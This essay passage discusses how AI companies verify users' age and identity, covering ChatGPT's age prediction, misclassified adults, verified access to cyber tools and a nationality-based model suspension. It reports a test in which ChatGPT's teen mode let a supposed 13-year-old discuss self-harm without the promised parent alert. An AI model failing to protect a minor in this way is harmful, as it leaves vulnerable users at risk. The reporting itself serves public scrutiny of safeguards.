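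OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced an age-prediction system for ChatGPT in January. The system considers when people use ChatGPT, how long they have had an account and what age they gave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. It also considers the topics they usually discuss, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's help page. Users flagged as likely minors get a version that limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play.

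OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a user's predicted age can change, so an adult may be moved from the ordinary version to the teenage one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this has happened to adults, who may then have to send an identity document or a video of their face to an outside company, Persona. Adults who would rather not do so have to accept a more limited product.

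A system can also fail to protect a user even when it has their age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes tests by Common Sense Media, an organisation that campaigns for children's safety online. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. OpenAI had promised to alert parents when a child might be in serious danger, but no alert came, either then or after an hour-long conversation in another test. The system already had the girl's supposed age and her account of what she wanted to do, so guessing these more accurately would not have helped.

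Verified access makes a claim of good intentions harder to fake. OpenAI began offering it to security professionals in February 2026, and by April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. Applicants must pass an identity check that includes a government document. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September individual members have also needed a physical security key or similar device to log in. This makes it harder for a thief to use a trusted person's account. Anthropic has a comparable programme for life scientists.

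A check like this would suit the firework technician, who has a licence to show. It would be less useful for a student learning the trade or a volunteer who maintains free software. Verifying who someone is also gives only indirect evidence of what they want, so companies still need to watch for misuse by people they have approved.

But knowing nothing about users can also lead to unfair treatment. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.
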